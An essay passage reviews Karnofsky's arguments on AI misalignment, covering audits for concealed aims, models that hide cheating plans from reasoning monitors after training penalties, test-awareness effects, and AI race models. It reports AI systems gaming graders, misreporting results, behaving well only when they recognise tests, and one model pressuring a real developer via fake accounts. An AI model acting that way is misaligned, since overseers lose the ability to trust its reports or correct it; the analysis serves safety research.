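A fall in incidents on the chart would be some evidence of safety if it were more likely with a safe model than with a concealing one. For example, if incidents would fall for 90% of safe models and 60% of concealing ones, that would leave 72 safe models and 12 concealing ones, and the chance that a model is concealing would drop from 20% to about 14%. The count of incidents may also be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats its own counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

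An audit can do better. Suppose it catches half of the concealing models and never flags a safe one. All 80 safe models pass, along with 10 concealing ones, so a model that passes has a 10 in 90 chance of concealing its aims, or about 11%. A second audit that caught half of the remaining 10 would lower this to about 6%. But if the second audit misses the same models as the first, the chance stays at about 11% no matter how often the company repeats it.

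The company also has to know how often its audit catches models that are hiding something. It can test the audit on models that researchers have trained to do this, but a model that recognises audits may be harder to catch. If the audit really catches only one concealing model in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of concealment from 20% to about 18%.

### Are dangerous aims hard to avoid?

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the starting figure should be far higher than 20% for an AI that can do important research. He read drafts of the Cold Takes series in late 2022 and told Karnofsky that it left out a key difficulty. Karnofsky summarised their long discussion of this difficulty in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

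Karnofsky and Soares considered a plan to train an AI to imitate an alignment researcher. Soares thought there were deep reasons why an AI able to make real scientific progress would be dangerous by default. A good researcher notices when an approach is failing, drops it and looks for better ways to think. Soares argued that an AI with that habit would also tend to notice that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any project. He expected it to adopt those aims much more readily than a lasting willingness to let people correct it. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did. One commenter on Karnofsky's summary thought Soares overrated how much research depends on abandoning bad ideas, and that finding useful ones among an enormous number of possibilities was harder.

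Soares's *Truth and advantage*, his written response to a draft of the measurement post, explains what he thought the four problems missed. It is a fact about the world that an AI can sometimes achieve more by deceiving people. Developers could try to keep the AI from noticing this, but Soares compares that to hiding the shape of the Earth from something good at geometry. Once the AI understands shadows, maps and trigonometry, it can work out that the Earth is round, and developers can't remove trigonometry without ruining the AI. They could instead train it never to act on the fact that deception can help it, but Soares expects it to meet the same opportunity later in a form its training doesn't cover.

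The AI in this account passes its tests honestly and isn't waiting for power. It becomes dangerous later, when it works something out. Even a perfect audit for concealed aims would find nothing, so the arithmetic above leaves out part of the risk that worries Soares. But his argument depends on a claim he makes "without much defense", that it is as hard to stop an AI exploiting an advantage as it is to stop it learning a truth. People regularly notice profitable chances to cheat and often don't take them. Soares's counterexample is Paul Tibbets, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima even though his mother presumably taught him not to hurt people. This one case shows that scruples can fail, but not that they usually do.

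Other people think the starting figure should be lower, because AI systems may not naturally learn to play the training game. Cotra had heard versions of this view. Honesty or obedience might be a simpler strategy than working out what the judges want, so training might settle on it even if it scored slightly worse. The order of learning could also matter, because a model gets rewards for being helpful long before it understands what training is. Helpfulness may be a settled habit by the time the model could start gaming its judges. Later training would then have to replace a habit that already works nearly everywhere to score better in the few cases where deception helps.

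Cotra found it risky to bet that training powerful enough to produce a transformative model would fail to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward. This is a good reply if deception often increases reward. It is less convincing if deception rarely does, because training then does little to push the model away from honesty. The behaviour described in the last section, where models cheat at an assigned task without pursuing a larger plan, fits a middle position. Models learn to exploit their judges' mistakes, but that alone doesn't give them aims that last beyond the task.

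### Training against deception

Two experiments from 2025 come close to testing the claim that correcting a model teaches it to hide its misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks where it could cheat. The model wrote out its reasoning as it worked, and a second model read that reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the flagged reasoning heavily enough during training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans to cheat.

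This result is the clearest support for the posts' prediction, since the penalty improved how the model's behaviour looked much more than it improved the behaviour itself. But the model was hiding a shortcut on a programming task, and the researchers could still discover the cheating by checking its work. There is also no evidence in the result that the model had a long-term aim to protect.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a less crude method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught models written principles against covert action, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being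 tested. Covert action fell when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning and rose when they reduced it. So some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests, though the experiment couldn't establish how much.

### Recognising a test

Newer models suspect much more often that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

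The 96% figure is striking, but a model that considers a possibility may not believe it or act any differently. It also matters how often the model has the same thought during real work, because a model that suspected a test almost everywhere couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only in tests.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Its investigators examine a model's internal state and judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. They judged that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

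A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect using a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the models were told in one added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

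Fable 5.2 had also done well on a wider set of such tasks, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Some of the runs marked as cheating looked at first like the grader's mistakes, but Fable had in fact misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have a loophole. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison with the added sentence covers only one task. Still, the result is close to what Karnofsky meant by the Lance Armstrong problem, because the model seems to have improved most where the trap was obvious.

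OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

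This is evidence against a simple version of the prediction, that models behave well for examiners and badly for everyone else. We can't learn much from it about the King Lear problem, because ordinary customers don't offer a model the chance to take over the world. It does mean that a safety score partly measures how well the model predicted what the examiners wanted, so the score is harder to interpret whether or not the model is honest.

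Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and some of its usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

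In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes everything is simulated, because a mistaken belief or a convenient excuse could otherwise hide a real fault.

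XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the evaluation. A and B had the same disagreement about their chart, and more tests that models can recognise won't resolve it. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do, is more promising, at least for misbehaviour that can occur in real use without doing irreversible harm.

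## Why each developer moves faster than it would like

If tests can't show whether a system is safe, a company on the verge of transformative AI has to decide whether to release it without knowing. It also won't know how close its rivals are. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem and compares it to racing through a minefield. Each runner wants to be ahead, but running too fast may set off a mine, and a single mine could kill everyone in the race.

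Competition to deploy AI differs from ordinary competition because one developer's mistake could be catastrophic for everyone. A carmaker that skimps on brakes mostly harms its own customers, and more careful carmakers can wait for it to fail. A careful AI developer's precautions won't protect it if another developer causes a catastrophe. It therefore can't just slow down and let the others go ahead, but if it rushes, it could cause the catastrophe itself. Karnofsky hoped that cautious actors, meaning companies and governments that take misalignment very seriously, would always be strong enough together to contain the incautious ones. He doubted that they could do this if they gave up building AI.

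### Action risk and inaction risk

Karnofsky describes two dangers facing Magma. Action risk is the chance that Magma's own system causes a catastrophe. Magma might want only to make money or cure cancer, and unwittingly train a system that takes control once it finds a way. Inaction risk is the chance that Magma holds back and somebody else, probably less careful, causes the catastrophe. Magma can remove the action risk by never building dangerous AI, but then it can do less about the inaction risk.

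Two AI companies can end up racing even if both would prefer to go slowly. Each worries that the other will deploy powerful AI first and with less care, so each speeds up. Distrust is enough to cause this, even if neither company is greedy or reckless. Each then sees the other hurrying, which confirms its distrust.

In 2026 many people at the leading companies described their position this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 of their employees, says that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement that AI development may soon have to slow down, although no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

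In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described nearly the same dilemma as Karnofsky's. Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He had come to think that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

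A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until they do. Still, such statements are much more evidence than Karnofsky had in 2022, when he supposed that leading developers might prefer to be more careful than competition allows.

### When waiting is the greater risk

Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, a developer should deploy a system if not deploying it is riskier than deploying it. He gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how the rule works.

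Suppose Magma thinks a rival is 60% likely to deploy a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Magma waits, the risk is 60% of 20%, or 12%. Magma's own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but releasing it would have a 50% chance of stopping the rival from deploying, perhaps by taking its customers. The risk from the rival would then fall to 6%. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes would be 95% times 94%, or about 89.3%, leaving a total risk of about 10.7%. This is slightly lower than the risk of waiting, so under the rule, Magma should deploy.

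If the risk from Magma's system is really 10%, the total risk is about 15.4%, and deploying was a mistake. The break-even point is about 6.4%, so underestimating the system's risk by a percentage point and a half reverses the answer, and nobody can measure that risk anywhere near that precisely. The answer also depends on how often Magma's release would stop the rival. Even if Magma's 5% estimate is right, the release has to stop the rival at least 39% of the time for deployment to be worthwhile.

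Karnofsky expected developers to misjudge these risks in their own favor, because it is easy to believe that your own systems are safer than other people's. Two companies can make this mistake at once. Suppose each has a system with a 10% risk but believes that its own risk is 5% and the other's is 20%. If they share Magma's other assumptions, both will conclude from the sum above that deploying makes the world safer, and both will deploy. The combined risk is then 19%.

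The rule can also justify much larger risks. By the same arithmetic, a company that is certain its rival will deploy a system with a 50% chance of catastrophe should accept a risk of up to a third from its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Karnofsky could imagine a case for knowingly taking a real risk of catastrophe because others were about to take a bigger one. He wanted this to be a last resort with a high bar, since whoever decides will be inclined to think the world is better off if they go first.

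The example also treats waiting as a one-time choice, but a company can wait three months and then decide again. If Magma could halve its own risk in that time and the rival is a year away, a short wait is better than deploying now. Whether to wait therefore depends a lot on how far ahead Magma is.

### If safety were cheap

Karnofsky thought the situation would still be nerve-wracking if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might try to build one without the extra effort. Suppose there are ten developers and each is independently 90% likely to make that effort. The chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one doesn't. With three developers, that risk would be 27%. For ten developers to bring it down to 10%, each would have to be about 99% likely to make the effort.

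This isn't the chance of a catastrophe, because a developer that skips the safety work may have a system too weak to do much harm, or may be lucky, or the others may contain the damage. The calculation also assumes that each developer decides independently, but companies that answer to the same regulators and hire from the same pool of researchers probably behave more alike. If all ten made the same choice, the chance of a failure would be only 10%, although all ten would then fail together. The calculation does support Karnofsky's narrower point that cheap safety measures are not enough when a single holdout can endanger everyone.

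### A model of the race

These examples assume a level of care for each developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care competing teams would choose. Its simple model has become a standard reference in arguments about AI races.

Some number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

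A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, and that win is now more dangerous, which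 lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
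|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of capability, and teams are safest when they don't know even their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only your own, as the table shows for lower enmity.

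Another exception is that adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

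The case where every team's capability is public is the most relevant to Magma. In that case, the leader takes more precautions as its lead over the second team grows, and complete precautions once the lead is at least *e*. In a close race it takes few precautions, however much it would like to be careful.

The model is more optimistic than the minefield because only the winner can cause a disaster. In Karnofsky's picture, a company that comes fourth can still deploy a dangerous system a year later, so extra competitors are probably worse than these formulas suggest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites theoretical work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed when an industry is more fragmented.

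### What changes when companies can respond to each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than that maximum. Both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while the more advanced company's AI is beyond what safety research can handle.

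If this risk is low, the companies always race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold AI to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. In the 2013 picture, by contrast, rivals are generally stuck with whatever danger their competition produces. Faster safety research and greater patience for future profits both make restraint easier to sustain.

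In a simple version of the model, the risk is constant once AI has outrun safety research. Joint restraint then earns the companies at least as much as a permanent race only if the yearly risk is at least (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race. Suppose, to use invented figures, that profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. The risk then has to be at least 5% a year. Below that, two companies that care only about profit would rather race. But a risk of just under 5% a year adds up to nearly 40% over a decade, which the public would hardly accept in return for faster profit growth. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

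They also conclude that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, whereas the 2013 result favoured keeping capabilities secret in many cases. If a company can hide its latest system for a while before deploying it, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so breaking the truce becomes more tempting. The two results are compatible. The 2013 result applies to a single contest with no chance to respond, where knowing how close your rival is gives you a reason to cut corners. In a long contest, seeing what your rival does lets you slow down without fearing that it is secretly speeding ahead. AI companies have been competing for years and watch each other closely, so the later model seems the better guide here.

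However, it assumes that safety research protects both companies equally and that only the more advanced company's AI creates danger. Under these assumptions, the company behind can catch up at full speed without adding any risk. In Karnofsky's minefield analogy, a trailing company that ignores safety research is one of the main worries.

People may not weigh risks as neatly as either model assumes. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The pre-planned comparison between risk levels didn't show the predicted result, and participants' general appetite for risk didn't explain their choices either. Playing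 a game is very different from running a company, but if companies behave similarly, one in second place may become reckless even when it knows the danger is high.

### Is the race partly a belief?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people are too quick to assume that AI companies and countries are trapped in a race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022), published on the same day as Karnofsky's minefield post, compares three simple games. In each game, two players choose whether to build AI, and building lowers a player's payoff by one unit.

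In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units. In the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. In the safety-or-suicide race, there is a 50% chance that building destroys everything and a 50% chance that the arms race carries on as before. Your average result in each game is:

| You | The other player | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
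|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Doesn't build | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Don't build | Doesn't build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Don't build | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the arms race, a player should build regardless of what the other player does. In the suicide race, a player should never build, even if the other player does. In the safety-or-suicide race, a player should do whatever they expect the other player to do. If both expect restraint, both hold back and lose nothing. If both expect a race, both build and lose six units on average, even though the technology and payoffs are the same.

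Grace suspects that the idea of a race has a stronger hold on people than the facts justify, because they find it natural to sort a complicated world into "us" and "them", and even expect an enemy to believe falsehoods if that would help it race. She also points out that countries have held back from valuable technologies, such as human cloning, without any formal agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. One reason it gives is that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

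She argues that racing may be a mistake even against an opponent who is already racing. In one of her examples, AI built with no safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. Putting all your effort into safety would cut your chance of winning from 50% to zero, but the opponent would get half the benefit of your safety work. On her model you should still put everything into safety, because getting the opponent halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety yourself.

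The imagined critic in her essay points out that this depends heavily on the opponent using your safety work. The critic also argues that if the other side will build AI anyway, even a small chance of surviving makes it worth trying to win, because so much depends on whose values shape the future. Someone who thinks this way will keep racing even when the chance of survival is low enough that almost anyone else would stop.

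I would add a reply that needs no assumption about anybody's values, only different estimates of the danger.

With Grace's payoffs, a player who puts the chance of doom below 45% should build regardless of what the other does. One who puts it between 45% and 90% should copy the other player, and one who puts it above 90% should never build. If one company puts it at 60% and its rival puts it at 10%, the rival will build regardless. The first company knows this and builds too, because it expects to lose seven units by building and ten by not building. It races to build a system it thinks will probably kill everyone, even though it is right about what its rival believes. Better communication would help only if it changed the rival's estimate, which is difficult when safety tests can't settle how dangerous the system is.

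Once the rival is building, the first company's decision is the same even if extinction is far worse than ten units, because extinction is equally likely whether or not the company joins in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same thing in a more elaborate model, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when each side moves.

But it cancels only if a second developer adds no danger of its own, which isn't true in a minefield. Suppose each company's system has an independent 60% chance of causing extinction, which counts as a loss of 100 units. If the first company joins in, the chance of extinction rises from 60% to 84% and the expected loss from 64 units to about 85, so it should stay out even though its rival is racing. The reply to Grace therefore works best for a company whose own system would add little risk or would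 make the rival's less dangerous. Most developers probably believe they are such a company, which is the bias Karnofsky warned about.

### How much of a lead does anyone have?

Magma's assumed margin of 6 to 24 months roughly matched guesses at the time. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also guessed that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could.

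Later estimates suggest that a single company has less time than that. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. There is less direct evidence about the gap between leading companies, but the leader's closest rival can't be further behind than the best open model, unless the leader made that model itself. So a typical leader would have had a lead of about three months at most, half the shortest lead Karnofsky assumed.

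The gap between countries was larger. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, which is just inside Karnofsky's range.

These figures come from benchmarks, mostly of released models, so a leader with a much stronger unreleased system could be further ahead than these figures indicate. They also reflect ordinary progress. If AI begins to do most AI research, three months might be enough for a great deal of safety work, but a rival's AI could also make a lot of progress in that time.

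On these estimates, a company is more likely to get Magma's margin from competitors as careful as itself than from its own lead. No American company seems to have had a six-month lead on its own. The American companies as a group were about seven months ahead of their Chinese rivals, but they could have used that time for safety only by slowing down together.

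## Technical measures a company could take, and how each could fail

Karnofsky's August 2022 alignment post lists what Magma could do if it had 6 to 24 months to spend on safety. The post draws heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, and Karnofsky had reservations about every item on the list. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Charlotte Siegmann, a researcher, wrote a long response that builds on his framework but is less hopeful about several parts of it.

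### What Magma would want from its systems

The post names four properties that would make a powerful AI safer. One is value-alignment, which means the AI pursues the objectives people would want it to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and why. This would reduce the risk most directly, but no judge can check for it, because people don't know what they would want if they understood far more than they do.

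Honesty is narrower and means answering fairly simple questions without deception. Magma could ask whether a particular person would end up safe, well informed and happy if the company followed the system's plan, and an honest "no" would rule out many routes to a takeover. Corrigibility means letting people alter the system or shut it down.

Legibility means actively helping people understand the system's reasoning. Suppose Magma asks for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available. A legible system would teach engineers enough to build and explain the panel themselves. An illegible one might produce baffling code and a list of instructions for factory workers, and point out that its instructions have always worked before.

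Nobody knew how to train an AI to be honest rather than just to seem honest to the best available judges, and corrigibility had the same problem. Karnofsky thought Magma should train for all four properties anyway, at least as far as its supervisors could check them. Lifland and Siegmann would prioritize among them. They valued honesty and legibility mainly as means to other ends, and thought that making a system twice as legible might not be worth making it 100 times less capable. But they doubted that any existing company was close to putting too much into safety.

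### Rewarding the right behaviour

The first line of work, accurate reinforcement, aims to stop training from rewarding deception by mistake. In Karnofsky's example, an AI writes a program that seems to work but also tampers with the development environment to make the results look better. If the judge misses the tampering, training strengthens the AI's habit of looking for tricks that judges miss.

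Magma could divide a task into pieces small enough to check, or have a second AI argue against the first one's answer. It could get the AI to teach its judges what it knows. It could also spend far more time on each judgment, which is practical if the system learns from few examples. Magma could penalise hard-to-detect kinds of cheating especially heavily when it catches them.

All this depends on judges accurately assessing a system that may know much more than they do. Even flawless rewards only shape behaviour in the situations that training contains, so the system could still behave badly in others.

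### Preparing for unfamiliar situations

To narrow that gap, Magma would use adversarial training, which means provoking bad behaviour and penalising it, as the companies in the catastrophe story do. Researchers can make small changes to an input and see whether bad behaviour becomes more likely, so they don't have to think up every input themselves.

Christiano proposed a "relaxed" version that would simulate inputs nobody can produce. For example, researchers might find out how a language model would continue a text that began with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022. In the same way, they might simulate a real chance for an AI to seize power. Karnofsky would have worried much less if this worked well, but it was only an idea.

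One of his notes describes five rounds of adversarial training. In the first, Magma finds and trains out bad behaviour in what it estimates to be the worst 1% of training cases. In the second, it does the same for the worst 1% of those cases, and so on. Five rounds narrow the cases to one in ten billion, so in some sense Magma has trained out the worst ten-billionth of the behaviour it would see if training went on long enough.

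Karnofsky warned that the risk of catastrophe in deployment would not necessarily be as low as 10^-10. That figure is a share of training situations, and deployment may bring situations that training never included, such as a real opportunity to disempower people. Magma's search method could also miss one kind of bad case entirely. If that kind makes up one in ten thousand training situations, it will still be a million times more common than 10^-10 after all five rounds. Even at a true failure rate of 10^-10, a system that does a billion tasks a day would fail about once every ten days.

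Karnofsky also hoped that a system that had met many fake opportunities would distrust a real one and leave it alone. The AISI incident of July 2026 gives reason to doubt this, because Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets weren't real and attacked them anyway. A system that suspects it is being tested will hold back only if it expects to be penalised in the test for what it is about to do.

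### Closing exploits

Magma would also try to remove its systems' opportunities to do harm, whatever their aims. It would patch security holes, restrict internet access during training, and watch for staff whom an AI could blackmail or mislead. Instead of handing a system a whole project, such as developing and manufacturing some technology, it would ask for a readable guide and have people and other AI systems check it. These precautions also improve training, since a system can't earn reward from an exploit that doesn't work.

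This fails if AI gets better at finding security holes than Magma and its AI helpers are at closing them. Karnofsky imagined systems giving security advice that looked clearly good but created new holes the systems could use. Patching a particular flaw may be quick, but some defences, such as a secure operating system, take a long time to develop even with AI's help. If a company puts off this slower work because its current systems seem too weak to be dangerous, one of them might escape and leave hidden ways in for its successors.

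### Audits and a $10 million offer

Magma would run random audits to find out whether these measures were working. It might take AI-written code that had already passed its checks and spend 100 times the usual effort examining it. If an audit found deception, Karnofsky thought Magma should conclude that its methods were failing, look for better ones and warn other companies.

Lifland and Siegmann weren't sure that making audits random would help. They pointed to a simulation in which very simple digital organisms adapted to random tests by playing dead some of the time. Many organisms were competing to reproduce, which is probably not how Magma would train its AI. But the two researchers expected advanced AI to be even better at getting around random tests.

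In Karnofsky's most unusual test, Magma in effect bribes an AI system to reveal whether it wants power. Magma chooses a system that it believes can't escape into the real world, and puts it in a virtual world where it is supposed to help weaker AI systems but could seize control of everything. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the virtual world whatever happens, and then to shut down both the world and the system. There is no penalty for seizing control, so a system that wants power has a reason to take it. Most tests become less useful once a model recognises them, but this one could work even if the system knows it is being tested, provided it believes the promise.

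The system might still behave well so that Magma will trust later systems, which could then take over the real world. Karnofsky thought this would be an unattractive gamble, because the system would give up $10 million of resources in the hope that some distant successor would reward it. He compared the system to people who discover that they live in a simulation. The simulation's makers wanted to train them to stay on Earth, but have promised to let them build a galaxy-wide utopia for millions of years if they choose. He thought people would probably build the utopia rather than hold back in the hope of tricking the makers. Lifland didn't find this argument convincing for very advanced AI, and thought Karnofsky should have compared the expected values directly.

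Whether the system should take the $10 million or hide its aims depends heavily on what those aims are, as a rough comparison with invented figures shows. Suppose it aims for AI to control as many resources as possible, doesn't care which AI does so, and values control of the real world at $500 trillion. The $10 million is one fifty-millionth of that, so the system should hide its aims if doing so raises the chance of a later takeover by more than one in 50 million. If it aims only to control resources itself, a takeover after its shutdown is worth nothing to it, so it should take the $10 million.

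Karnofsky calls a goal indexical if it refers to the system that has it, as in "I personally control many paperclips" rather than "the world contains many paperclips." The test is best at exposing systems with indexical goals, but these are probably the less dangerous ones, because a system with an indexical goal has little reason to behave well now for a successor's benefit if it expects Magma to replace it soon.

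### Digital neuroscience

If Magma could read a system's aims from its internal state, it wouldn't have to infer them from behaviour. Karnofsky describes several levels of this ability on Cold Takes. "Basic mind-reading" would show whether a system's statements contradict what it internally represents as true, or whether the system has a strange aim. More advanced methods would show how that aim arose, or let people rewrite it directly. Assuming transformative AI was less than a decade away, he put the chance of achieving even the basic level in time at around 50/50.

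Training on readings of a system's internal state might only teach the system to make that state look honest. Karnofsky thought the readings might be more useful for testing than for training, because a system that has never been penalized for its internal state has had no pressure to disguise it. Lifland and Siegmann suggest training with one tool and saving a second, as different as possible, to check whether the system has only learned to produce good readings on the first.

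By 2026 researchers had made some progress towards basic mind-reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models trained at Anthropic. The first turns a snapshot of another model's internal activity into a description in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Their reward depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

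Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The researchers checked such findings with other methods. These checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable.

Understanding a whole model is proving much harder. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them down into parts, but it now gives more priority to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already uses monitors that work by translating a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider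 such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

They are increasingly needed because an easier method, reading the reasoning that models write out, is becoming less reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this method but warned that the opportunity to use it might not last. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

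### Limited AI, and rewarding plans instead of outcomes

Magma could also build systems that are less dangerous because they are limited. A system might know nothing about human psychology, or have aims that extend only a few hours ahead. It might write the code a particular programmer would write, rather than the code that best achieves some goal. Cold Takes suggests combining such systems into teams. For example, a slow system could consider hundreds of options for each line of code, and a fast one could learn to imitate its choices.

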